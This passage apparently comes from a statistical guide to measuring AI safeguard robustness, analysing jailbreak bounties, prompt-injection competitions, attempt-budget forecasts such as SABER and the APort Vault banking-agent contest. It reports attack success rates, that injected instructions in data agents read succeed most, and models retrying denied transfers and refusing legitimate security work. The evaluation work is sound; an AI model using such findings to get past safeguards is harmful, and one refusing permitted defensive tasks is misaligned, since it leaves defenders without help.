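If every hour had the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate at one per 1,573 hours, or one per 1,081 using the low end of the interval for total hours. But an expert is more likely to succeed in a given hour than a beginner, and the thirtieth hour of a campaign may be more productive than the first. Counting people instead of hours avoids the assumption that all hours are equal. With no successes among 183 participants, at most 1.6% of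 similar people would succeed with similar effort, at 95% confidence. Active participants spent about 26 hours each on average, so neither bound applies to someone with six months.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Because some systems were tested more than others, they compared the number of "high-risk" attacks found per thousand queries. An attack was high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The intervals below are exact intervals for rare counts. They are too narrow because they treat queries as independent.

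| System | High-risk attacks | Queries | Rate per 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The production version has the lowest observed rate, but its interval includes the rates of all the others. For the last two systems, the researchers raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with grading guides. These changes probably made participants more effective, which would favor the newer systems in the comparison, but nobody measured the size of the effect.

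Cunningham and colleagues also report how long each discovery took. The only high-risk attack on the production version took 30 hours to find, while all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure leaves out everyone who gave up. A tester can include those people with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Its simplest form divides the total hours by the number of discoveries, which gives one discovery per 1,736 hours, with an interval from one per 312 hours to one per 69,000.

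Expert time is now a common measure of the strength of a system's defenses. The UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to break the first, and more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's then newest chatbot.

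These times are informative because the attackers were highly skilled and succeeded, but each is close to a single observation. The exponential distribution is the standard model for waiting times with a constant chance of success. Under this model, one discovery time of seven hours gives a 95% interval for the average from 1.9 to 277 hours. Times from several experts working separately on the same system would give a much better estimate. The institute expects a novice would need far longer, so the result shouldn't be converted into a rate for ordinary users.

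### Attackers better than anyone in the sample

A random sample of attackers gives some information about more skilled attackers in the same population. If the 60 attackers in the invented test were such a sample, the chance that the next one would be more skilled than all of them is 1 in 61, or 1.6%. With 95% confidence, at most 4.87% of the population is more skilled than the best of the 60. But the sample puts no limit on how much more skilled those people are. They could succeed on 30% of attempts or on all of them. A mixed model can estimate their success rate, but only by extending the assumed normal curve beyond the data.

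Even the 4.87% figure doesn't apply to attackers from a different population, and adding more volunteers would only narrow the interval for volunteers. To learn about a professional team, the tester has to recruit people with similar skills, time and tools.

The two-stage system in the table shows how much differences between attackers can matter. In 569,000 queries, no participant in the reward program found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions. The rule of three would put the upper bound at about 5 such attacks per million queries. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

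## From one attempt to many

A system can block 99% of attempts and still be almost certain to fail against an attacker who keeps trying. The chance of at least one breach depends on the breach rate per attempt and on the *attempt budget* *k*, the number of attempts an attacker gets.

### The formula for repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When attempts are independent, the probability that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The attacker gets through unless every attempt fails, so:

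Pr(at least one breach in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At a breach rate of 1%, the chance of at least one breach is 9.6% with 10 attempts, 63.4% with 100 and 99.3% with 500. If the breach rate is *p*, an attacker has a 50% chance of success after about 0.69/*p* attempts, which is 69 at a rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Raising the block rate from 99% to 99.9% therefore means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That may deter a person typing messages, but an automated tool can easily make 693 attempts.

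Some published results now cover several attempt budgets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With *p* set to 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is roughly right, and 99% for 100, which is much too high. The formula is also too high for a newer model with lower success rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers targeting Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, where the formula gives 3.0%.

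### Why a single rate misleads

The formula fails in these cases because it uses the same breach rate for every attacker and every goal. In the invented test, a uniform rate of 1% would mean that 39.5% of attackers succeed within 50 tries, or about 24 of the 60, but only six did. The formula also understates the risk from the best attacker. At attacker A's observed rate of 24%, the chance of at least one breach is 94% within 10 tries and over 99.99% within 50.

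When attackers have different success rates, using their average rate overestimates how many will succeed, because one person's repeated successes raise the average without adding another successful attacker. The curve 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* flattens as *p* rises, so averaging it over these attackers gives a lower result than applying it to their average rate.

A more general formula holds even when attempts aren't independent:

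Pr(at least one breach in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₖ)

Here *h*ⱼ is the chance that attempt *j* succeeds if all earlier ones failed. In a group of attackers with mixed ability, *h* falls with each attempt because those who haven't yet succeeded are increasingly the weaker ones. Under the beta-binomial model fitted to the invented test, *h* is 0.96% for the first attempt and 0.07% for the fiftieth. If attackers learn, *h* can rise instead, and the simple formula may understate the danger.

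For budgets no larger than the test, a tester can estimate the share of successful attackers directly. If an attacker had *s* breaches in *n* attempts, the estimate is the fraction of all possible selections of *k* attempts that include at least one breach:

1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Averaging over attackers gives the third column below. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this estimator is unbiased but works only if *n* is at least *k*. Estimates for *k* larger than *n* require a model.

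| Attempts per attacker | Uniform rate of 1% | Direct estimate | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | not available | 12.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | not available | 20.0% |

The lower figures are not very reassuring for a system that many people attack. If 10% of attackers succeed within 50 tries, the chance that at least one of 30 independent attackers succeeds is 96%, using the original formula with attackers in place of attempts.

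Breach rates vary between goals as well as between attackers. In the 2026 competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, participants made an average of 324 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 for each of the 37 goals. If every goal had received that many attempts and had a breach rate of 0.5%, participants should have achieved about 30 goals, but they achieved only 13. Some goals may have received few attempts, but others were probably much harder than average.

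### Predicting the next attempts after a clean record

If all 3,000 attempts in a test fail, one standard calculation gives a 95% chance of at least one breach in the next 3,000, and another gives 50%.

The first uses the 95% upper limit on the breach rate. At that rate, the next *n* attempts have the same 5% chance of all failing as the first *n* did, so the chance of at least one breach among them is 95%, whatever the value of *n*.

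The second starts from a uniform prior. After *m* failures in a row, this prior gives the next attempt a 1/(*m* + 2) chance of success. The probability that *n* failures are followed by *n* more is then:

[(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)] × [(*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3)] × … × [2*n*/(2*n* + 1)] = (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving only the first numerator and the last denominator. When *n* is large, the result is close to one half, so the chance of a breach is about 50%.

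The 95% is the probability of a breach if the true rate were as high as the clean record reasonably allows. It depends on the chosen level of caution, and a 99% upper limit would make it 99%. The 50% is a forecast that averages over all possible rates, weighted by how plausible each one is after the test. The first figure suits an operator who needs to rule out a bad outcome, and the second suits one who is planning for the expected number of incidents.

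| Further attempts after 3,000 failures | Rate at the 95% upper limit | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 50.0% | 29.3% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 90.9% | 69.8% |

Other priors can give far lower forecasts. Someone who gave even odds beforehand that the system was impossible to breach, and otherwise used the uniform prior, would put the chance of a breach in the next 3,000 attempts below 0.02%. Frequent breaches are likely under the uniform prior, so a clean record shifts almost all the probability to the system being impossible to breach.

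If *q* is the probability that a run of *n* attempts is clean, the probability of a clean run followed by a run with a breach is *q*(1 − *q*). This can't exceed 25%, so a tester who plans two equal runs can say in advance, without a prior, that the chance of the first being falsely reassuring in this way is at most 25%. That limit no longer applies after a clean first run, because the 25% is a share of all cases, including those in which the first run had a breach.

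If attempts by the same attacker are correlated, the tester can again count attackers instead of attempts. Suppose 60 independent attackers have each failed 50 times. The chance that at least one of the next 60 attackers succeeds within 50 tries is then 95% by the first of the same two calculations and about 50% by the second.

### Forecasting 1,000 tries from 100

When a test does produce breaches, their distribution gives some information about larger budgets. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting method called SABER, which models differences between goals rather than between attackers. In this model, each goal has its own breach rate for a given attack method, target model and judge, and these rates follow a beta distribution.

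The tester first makes *n* tries at each goal and counts the breaches. The next step is to estimate *a* and *b* in Beta(*a*, *b*) with the beta-binomial fit described earlier, using goals as the clusters. The fitted distribution then gives the expected share of goals that attackers haven't reached after *k* tries:

unreached share = [Γ(*a* + *b*)/Γ(*b*)] × [Γ(*b* + *k*)/Γ(*a* + *b* + *k*)] ≈ [Γ(*a* + *b*)/Γ(*b*)] × *k*^(−*a*)

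Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation on the right is the scaling law, under which each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the unreached share by 10^(−*a*). A small *a* means that many goals have breach rates near zero, so the unreached share falls slowly. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small *a* makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.

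Their preferred version starts from the share observed after *n* tries, so it needs only *a* from the fit:

unreached share after *k* tries = (unreached share after *n* tries) × (*n*/*k*)^*a*

Suppose 25% of goals remain unreached after 100 tries and *a* is 0.37. The forecast for 1,000 tries is 25% × 0.1^0.37, or 10.7% unreached, so attackers would reach 89.3% of the goals.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

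Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They ran 10,000 tries per request for each of the 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They then drew 100 of those tries at random, forecast the share of requests that the attack would succeed on within 1,000 tries, and compared the forecast with the full data. They repeated this five times.

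The naive baseline puts each request's observed breach rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and averages the results. If a request has no breaches in 100 tries, its predicted chance of a breach is zero for any number of tries. The same method would predict that the 54 unsuccessful attackers in the invented test never succeed, so its forecast could not exceed 10%.

The abstract gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the baseline, a reduction of 86.2%. The introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points and the reduction as 89.6%. The 12 errors in the results table average 1.66 points, so the abstract's figures are the ones to use.

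In the worst case, SABER predicted 82.5% when the true share was 88.6%. Its forecast was too low in nine of the 12 cases, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to underestimate risk. In a safety test, underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. One of the other three cases was trivial because the attack reached every request and both methods predicted 100%.

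SABER can also estimate how many tries an attack needs to succeed on 95% of the requests. Using data from 200 tries per request, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 tries in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

Feng and colleagues propose a confidence interval for their preferred version that allows for error in *a* but treats the starting share as exact. If the claim covers a wider set of goals, this interval is too narrow, because a starting share of 25% from 159 requests has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The interval also assumes that the beta distribution is correct.

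#### Rankings that reverse

Which of two attack methods succeeds more often can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench judge, ADV-LLM did better than text augmentation on one try. The fitted distributions imply success rates of about 27% and 15%. By 15 tries, text augmentation was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

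The values of *a* explain the reversal. For ADV-LLM, *a* was 0.16, so a tenfold increase in tries left 69% of the unreached requests unreached. For text augmentation, *a* was 0.37, which left 43%. ADV-LLM was very effective against some requests and nearly useless against others. A one-try result therefore can't establish which method or system would look better with more tries.

#### Where to spend the tries

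For forecasting, too, it is best to spread tries over many goals. In a simulation with 10,000 tries in total, Feng and colleagues got the most stable estimate of *a* from about 10 tries at each of 1,000 goals. If the list of goals is fixed, the tester can spend more tries on the hard ones. Kazdan and colleagues, who forecast with a similar beta-binomial fit, recommend always making the next try at the goal that currently looks hardest. A forecast for 1,000 tries hardly depends on whether a goal's breach rate is 25% or 75%, but it depends a lot on whether the rate is 0.01% or 0.1%. In their simulations, this strategy did at least as well as dividing the tries evenly.

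### When the beta assumption fails

Forecasts for large budgets depend on the goals or attackers with breach rates close to zero, and a small test provides the least information about these. On any single goal, the chance of continued failure falls exponentially with the number of tries. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average of this chance over many goals follows a power law, like SABER's, only if the distribution of breach rates near zero also follows one. A beta distribution always does, but the breach rates of real goals may not. In data on Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded on every request within the available tries, so there was no group of very hard requests and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

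Feng and colleagues tested the fit statistically in 12 cases. Nine passed, two failed and one was marginal. In the last three, unusually many requests had breach rates near 0% or 100%. The forecasts for the two failures were off by only 0.5 and 2.3 points, but the marginal case had the largest error of all, 6.05 points. Passing doesn't prove that a forecast is good either, because 100 tries are too few to distinguish a breach rate of 0.01% from zero.

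A longer-range forecast is a harder test. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, fitted statistical models to 100 tries per goal on two small open AI models and used them to forecast results at 10,000 tries. The beta model's forecast of the share of goals still unreached was typically off by a factor of 1.7 for one AI model and 1.9 for the other, compared with 1.2 for an alternative with a log-normal tail. The automated judge flagged many harmless answers, but the alternative also did better under stricter judging. Biroli also found that when the list of goals is short, the hardest goal eventually determines the whole curve, so the curve's shape at large budgets may reflect the list more than the system.

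The beta distribution can also overestimate the success rate. It gives every goal some chance of a breach, so its forecast always approaches 100% as the budget grows. But some goals may be impossible if a program blocks certain actions without exception. Feng and colleagues extend the model so that a share π of the goals has a breach rate of exactly zero, and the success rate levels off at 1 − π. π is hard to estimate for the same reason that any clean record is hard to interpret, which is that an impossible goal and a very hard one can both produce only failures.

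Forecasts for the invented test vary widely. If its 54 unsuccessful attackers have no chance at all, about 10% of all attackers would succeed within 1,000 tries. The beta-binomial model predicts 20%. If each of the 54 instead has a breach rate of 0.05%, about 45% of all attackers would succeed within 1,000 tries, yet there would still be a 26% chance of all 54 failing in 50 tries each. The data are compatible with all three forecasts, so a tester who extrapolates should report results under more than one assumption about the tail and avoid going far beyond the tested number of tries.

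Another approach focuses on the most vulnerable queries instead of fitting the whole distribution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of maximums, to forecast how risk grows with the number of queries a deployed model receives. The paper leaves better tail checks and uncertainty estimates to future work, so this approach doesn't yet remove the problem.

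These forecasts also assume that each try is independent and has a fixed chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues state that this excludes attackers who adapt to earlier replies. SABER's accuracy on automated, repeated attempts therefore doesn't show that the method would work for a human team.

### The 2025 agent competition

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger test of repeated human attempts. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts between March 8 and April 6, 2025. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios for prizes totaling $171,800. They succeeded in 3.4% of attempts and 12.7% of user sessions. The session success rate was 5.7% for attacks made directly in conversation and 27.1% for instructions hidden in data that the agent read.

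Gray Swan reports that every model failed on every target behavior at least once, including the most robust model, which participants breached in only 1.47% of chats. Each of the 968 combinations of model and scenario received about 1,860 attempts on average. With that many independent attempts, even a combination with a breach rate of 0.25% would have a 99% chance of at least one breach. The result shows that every system could be breached, but a very large test would usually give the same result for systems with quite different breach rates.

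The competition's best-known finding, that most agents fail on most target behaviors within 10 to 100 queries, comes from a second experiment. The researchers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge, kept up to five for each combination of behavior and model, and replayed these 4,700 attacks against 19 models. Attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviors with one query per behavior, depending on the model, and on nearly all behaviors with ten queries for most models. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the competition, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

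These 10 to 100 queries don't include the 1.8 million attempts it took to find the attacks. The result describes an attacker who already has working methods, and a beginner would probably need many more tries. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the 2026 competition on the same Claude or GPT model each had breached, and at least half worked again, although the original breach rates for the Claude models were only 0.5% to 1.3% per attempt. An attacker's chance of success can therefore jump from around 1% to 50% or more after one discovery, and no formula with a constant *p* can represent both stages.

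## Denial rates at different policy strictness and the headline rate

How often a system stops attacks also depends on how strict its policy is, which can range from permitting nearly everything to permitting nothing. A test that covers several policies produces a denial rate for each. Pooling the results gives a headline rate that depends partly on how many requests came under each policy.

For example, Uchibeke's company ran a contest called APort Vault to demonstrate its policy check. For five days in March 2026, participants tried to persuade AI bank tellers to transfer money. CTFtime (2026), a site that lists hacking contests, describes five levels, each with a different teller and policy. Level 1 permitted transfers of up to $50,000 to anyone. Level 2 permitted three recipients and Level 3 only one, with lower limits. Level 4 also required an audit code, and Level 5 permitted no transfers.

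Overall, the check denied 2,419 of 4,437 transfer requests, or 54.5%. Uchibeke gives separate counts only for Levels 1 and 5, but subtracting them from the totals gives combined figures for the other three levels. The total of 4,526 attempts comes from *APort Vault CTF*, a company blog post by Uchibeke, and the total of 2,027 wins comes from a second, *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions*.

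| Policy | Attempts | Block rate | Policy decisions | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (permissive) | 788 | 25.4% | 586 | 0.9% |
| Levels 2 to 4 | 2,859 | 49.7% | 1,940 | 25.9% |
| Level 5 (permits nothing) | 879 | 100% | 1,911 | 100% |
| All levels | 4,526 | 55.2% | 4,437 | 54.5% |

The overall block rate and denial rate are almost equal by coincidence. At Levels 1 to 4, the block rate was much higher than the denial rate because the model stopped many attempts before they reached the check. Level 5 raised the overall denial rate more than the overall block rate because it accounted for 43% of the decisions but only 19% of the attempts.

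### The headline as a weighted average

The overall denial rate is the average of the three groups' rates, each weighted by its share of the decisions:

(0.132 × 0.9%) + (0.437 × 25.9%) + (0.431 × 100%) = 54.5%

Level 5 supplied 79% of all the denials. Other weights give very different headlines from the same three denial rates.

| Weighting | Level 1 | Levels 2 to 4 | Level 5 | Headline denial rate |
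|---|---|---|---|---|
| By decisions, as published | 13% | 44% | 43% | 54.5% |
| By attempts | 17% | 63% | 19% | 35.9% |
| Equal for the three groups | 33% | 33% | 33% | 42.3% |
| By decisions, without Level 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 62.7% |
| By decisions, without Level 5 | 23% | 77% | 0% | 20.1% |
| A bank with mostly permissive agents | 80% | 20% | 0% | 5.9% |

The headline rate could be anything from 0.9% to 100%, depending on the weights. It would have risen if more people had tried Level 5, even with no change to the software. No weighting is correct in general. The last row would be most useful to a bank with that mix of policies, if its attackers made similar requests.

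### How retries raise the denial rate

Level 5 has so much weight in the headline rate partly because attackers often repeat denied requests. Level 5 produced 2.2 decisions per attempt, compared with 0.7 at Level 1. If 100 attackers make one request each and the policy forbids 40 of the requests, the denial rate is 40%. If each of those 40 attackers repeats the request once, the check denies 80 of 140 requests, or 57%, although it has stopped the same 40 attackers. Counting each Level 5 attempt at most once, and leaving the other levels unchanged, would lower the contest's headline rate from 54.5% to 40.7% or less.

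The repeats don't all come from attackers. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 of the contest's attacks against 14 newer models, with and without the policy check. The replays sent either the attacker's last message or the full sequence, so no attacker could adapt to a denial. Even so, the 4,960 Level 5 replays that contained a transfer request produced 9,385 requests, an average of 1.9 each. Uchibeke reports that models frequently tried again after a denial. The Level 5 instructions also told the model to call the transfer tool and said that a guard would intercept the call. The contest's 2.2 decisions per attempt therefore can't be read as a measure of attackers' persistence.

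A tester can avoid this inflation by reporting the share of attempts with at least one denial as well as the share of decisions.

### What the model had already stopped

An attack on such a system succeeds only if the model requests the transfer and the check allows it:

attack success rate = (share of attempts with a request) × (share of those that the check allows)

At Level 1, the model stopped 195 of 781 attempts (25.0%) and the check stopped 5 of the remaining 586 (0.9%), so 581 attempts (74.4%) got past both. These counts leave out the seven early wins that the check didn't record.

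The same calculation isn't possible for Level 5, because the March figures don't include how many of its 879 attempts led to a request. The second blog post claims that attackers convinced the model 879 times, but that counts every attempt as a request. Even a request wouldn't show that the model was persuaded, given the instructions at that level.

The replays show how often models make a request when no check follows. The figures cover all 14 models.

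| Level | Replays without the check | Replays with a transfer request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,594 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 25,901 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 15,969 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 34,972 | 79.4% |
| 5 | 22,320 | 25.3% |

The request rate doesn't fall steadily as policies get stricter. Level 4 has the highest rate because its instructions allow documented payments to one approved recipient, and nearly all the requests named that recipient. Each attack belongs to a single level, so differences between levels reflect the combined effects of the policy, the teller's instructions and the people who chose to attack that level.

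### Denial by construction

The denial rate at Level 5 is 100% because the policy's list of allowed action types is empty. The published algorithm checks each request against that list, so working software has to deny every request, however persuasive the attacker. Uchibeke calls the level unwinnable by design in the second blog post, and in *APort Vault* describes the zero successes in the Level 5 replays as structural rather than empirical.

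According to Uchibeke, every win in the contest was a transfer the policy allowed. If a breach means a transfer the policy forbids, the contest had essentially no breaches, even at Level 1, where attackers won three quarters of the time. A test that defines success by the policy can show whether the software enforces the policy, but not whether the policy is good.

Enforcement is still worth testing because software has faults. There may be a route to the money that avoids the check, or the check may accept a malformed request. The contest provides some evidence on the second point, since the check denied 173 requests that lacked required fields or contained the wrong type of data, including 150 at Level 5.

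The reasons for denials can also reveal unexpected behavior. Across all levels, the check denied 1,453 requests because the policy didn't list the action. Even if all of these were at Level 5, they and the 150 malformed requests would leave at least 308 Level 5 denials with some other reason. The published algorithm doesn't obviously explain those denials, because it looks for the action before it applies any detailed rules. They may be harmless, for example if the deployed software ran its checks in a different order. But a tester should confirm that each denial happened for the intended reason, because a request denied by accident may get through after an update.

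#### The upper bound for Level 5

If none of 879 independent attempts succeeds, the zero-breach formula gives a 95% upper bound of 0.34% on the success rate per attempt. The 879 attempts here were probably not independent. The check gives the same answer whenever it receives the same request under the same policy, so repeating a request adds almost no evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how many people independently looked for a fault.

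Uchibeke's evaluation section doesn't give the number of participants. The second blog post mentions 459 internet addresses, 306 logged-in players and 845 anonymous sessions. The last two figures add up to 1,151, the total number of sessions, so the 306 is probably a count of sessions too. One person can have several sessions. In the attack data Uchibeke later released, 853 Level 5 attempts came from 210 sessions.

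| Independent trials without a success | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 20 attackers | 13.9% of attackers |
| 50 attackers | 5.8% of attackers |
| 100 attackers | 3.0% of attackers |
| 210 sessions | 1.4% of sessions |
| 879 attempts | 0.34% of attempts |

If only 50 people seriously tried Level 5, up to 5.8% of similar people might get through with similar effort. The figure may be too low for determined attackers. On CTFtime, one participant quoted a contest message that described the level as intentionally unwinnable, which would discourage anyone from spending long on it. Another reported attacking the software directly and getting the same denial each time, but Uchibeke notes that most participants relied on persuasion, which targets the model rather than the check, which never reads the conversation.

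The blog posts also claim that the data support conclusions "at 99% CI", but a data set of any size can have a 99% interval. For 879 independent attempts, the 99% upper bound is 0.52%, compared with 0.34% at 95% confidence.

### Caveats and changing denominators

Uchibeke lists several limits to the comparison between Levels 1 and 5. Participants volunteered and chose their own levels, and the people Level 5 attracted were more persistent. The median attempt had two turns at both levels, but Level 5 had more very long attempts. The contest covered only banking, and participants couldn't see the policy specification. Because participants weren't randomly assigned to levels, the drop in attacks' success from 74.6% to 0% doesn't measure the policy's effect on comparable attackers. The lack of random assignment matters less than usual here because Level 5 would have denied any attacker.

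Conditions also changed during the event. Uchibeke wrote on CTFtime that the organizers had added hints after many people got stuck. One participant complained that information needed for Levels 2 to 4 appeared only after several days. Uchibeke replied that nothing consequential had changed. If the participant was right, the success rates for those levels combine attempts made with and without the needed information.

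The paper and the company's publicity use different denominators for the 74.6% success rate. In the paper, the rate is 588 of 788 attempts at Level 1. In the post *We Ran a $5,000 AI Agent Adversarial Testbed*, Uchibeke gives the same rate for about 1,150 attempts in 1,151 sessions, the total for all five levels, which would mean about 858 successes. Uchibeke also describes the 74.6% as the result with no authorization layer, although the check was running at Level 1 and denied five requests.

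The second blog post reports a denial rate of about 62% at Levels 2 to 5, or "about 2,340 of 3,738" decisions. The correct count is 2,414 of 3,851. The post multiplied the denial rate by 3,738, which is the number of attempts at those levels. It also says that 4,437 of the 4,526 attempts reached the check, which would leave 89 that didn't, but about 195 attempts at Level 1 alone never reached it. The 4,437 is a count of decisions, so subtracting it from the number of attempts doesn't give the number that never reached the check.

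The post's approximate denial rates for the middle levels are 35%, 50% and 70%. Any weighted average of these must be at least 35%, but the paper's counts give 26% for the three levels combined. Until someone publishes the underlying counts, the combined 26% is the only usable figure from the contest for these levels.

### An interval for each policy

A report should give a separate count, rate and interval for each policy. If decisions were independent, the 95% Wilson intervals for the contest's denial rates would be 0.4% to 2.0% at Level 1, 24.0% to 27.9% at Levels 2 to 4, and 99.8% to 100% at Level 5. Allowing for clustering would widen these intervals. With a design effect of 7.6, as in the invented test, the interval for Levels 2 to 4 would be 20.9% to 31.6%.

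The counts for the middle levels differ too much between replays to combine. The intervals below again treat requests as independent, so they are too narrow.

| Level | Requests the check evaluated | Denied | Denial rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,928 | 16 | 0.8% | 0.5% to 1.3% |
| 2 | 683 | 106 | 15.5% | 13.0% to 18.4% |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 10% to 70% |
| 4 | 24,951 | 79 | 0.3% | 0.25% to 0.39% |
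| 5 | 9,385 | 9,385 | 100% | 99.96% to 100% |

The pooled denial rate for Levels 2 to 4 is 0.7%, because Level 4 supplies 97% of the requests. Adding Level 5 raises it to 27.3%. For this reason, Uchibeke avoids using a pooled figure for Levels 2 to 5 as a headline. The rate at Level 4 is low because models there mostly asked for payments that the policy allows, so it doesn't mean that the policy was weak.

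At Levels 2 to 4, payments went to recipients that the policy forbids in 140 of 76,842 replays without the check and in none of 69,297 with it. The 140 came from 24 of 790 sessions, including 67 from one session. Uchibeke therefore quotes an upper bound of 0.38% per session for the protected system, instead of the 0.0043% per replay that would follow if replays were independent. The zero at Levels 2 to 4 is more informative than the zero at Level 5, because the same policies let 25,370 replays end in a permitted payment.

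Once each policy has its own rate, a reader can reweight the rates to match a real deployment. If *w*ₕ is the share of requests expected under policy *h*, *d*ₕ its denial rate and *n*ₕ the number of decisions in the test, then:

reweighted rate = Σ *w*ₕ*d*ₕ

standard error = √[Σ *w*ₕ² × *d*ₕ(1 − *d*ₕ)/*n*ₕ]

The bank with 80% of its requests under the Level 1 policy and 20% under policies like those of the middle levels has a rate of 5.9%, with a standard error of 0.36 percentage points. A design effect of 7.6 for both groups would raise the standard error to 1.0 point. The formula treats the weights as known, so a bank unsure of its mix should repeat the calculation with several mixes.

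### Wrongly denied requests

A high denial rate is easy to achieve by denying everything. To show that a check can tell forbidden requests from legitimate ones, a tester also has to measure how often it denies the legitimate ones. If a share π of requests is forbidden, and the check denies a share *s* of the forbidden requests and *f* of the legitimate ones, then:

denial rate = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*

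At Level 5, the check denies every request, so *s* (the share of forbidden requests it denies) and *f* (the share of legitimate requests it denies) are both 100%. In normal use, forbidden requests are usually rare, so *f* matters most. If 1 request in 1,000 is forbidden, *s* is 99% and *f* is 1%, the check denies about ten legitimate requests for each forbidden one it stops.

The difference *s* − *f* shows how well a check discriminates. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) applies this measure to two text-only filters when the content arrives as an image. Neither filter blocked any of the 100 harmful inputs, 100 harmless inputs that looked suspicious, or 100 ordinary inputs, so the difference was zero for both. The filters never received the content and so blocked nothing, whereas Level 5 blocks everything. When the same content arrived as text, their block rates were 87 and 80 percentage points higher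 for harmful inputs than for ordinary ones.

APort Vault can't provide a value for *f* because all its requests came from attacks. Uchibeke says this and declines to present the check's 99.27% allow rate at Levels 2 to 4 as a measure of accuracy or usefulness.

#### Refusals of legitimate work

Models' own refusals need the same treatment. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defended computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%, with a 95% interval of 10.9% to 13.5% if requests were independent. The refusal rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3.

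The average combines very different refusal rates for different tasks. Models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% of those about analyzing malware and none about analyzing logs. The study's charts show intervals, but the text doesn't give the number of requests for each task. A rate of 43.8% could be 7 of 16, with an interval from 23% to 67%, or 219 of 500, with an interval from 40% to 48%.

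The automatic refusal counter was also unreliable. In a sample of 200 responses, it counted 50% as refusals, while people counted 35%. The overall 12.2% is therefore probably too high, but we can't simply scale it down because the sample had a much higher share of refusals than the full data. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale, Campbell (2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says that including vague, unhelpful answers would raise it. But according to the study's methods section, the figure already includes them.

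More recent models also differ in how often they refuse harmless requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for hazards and recorded how often they refused. Its confidence intervals account for clustering.

| Model | Refused for toxins | Refused for harmless sequences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% (73.8% to 88.3%) | 37.6% (32.7% to 42.6%) | 45.2 points |
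| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% (63.7% to 84.6%) | 6.6% (4.2% to 9.4%) | 69.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

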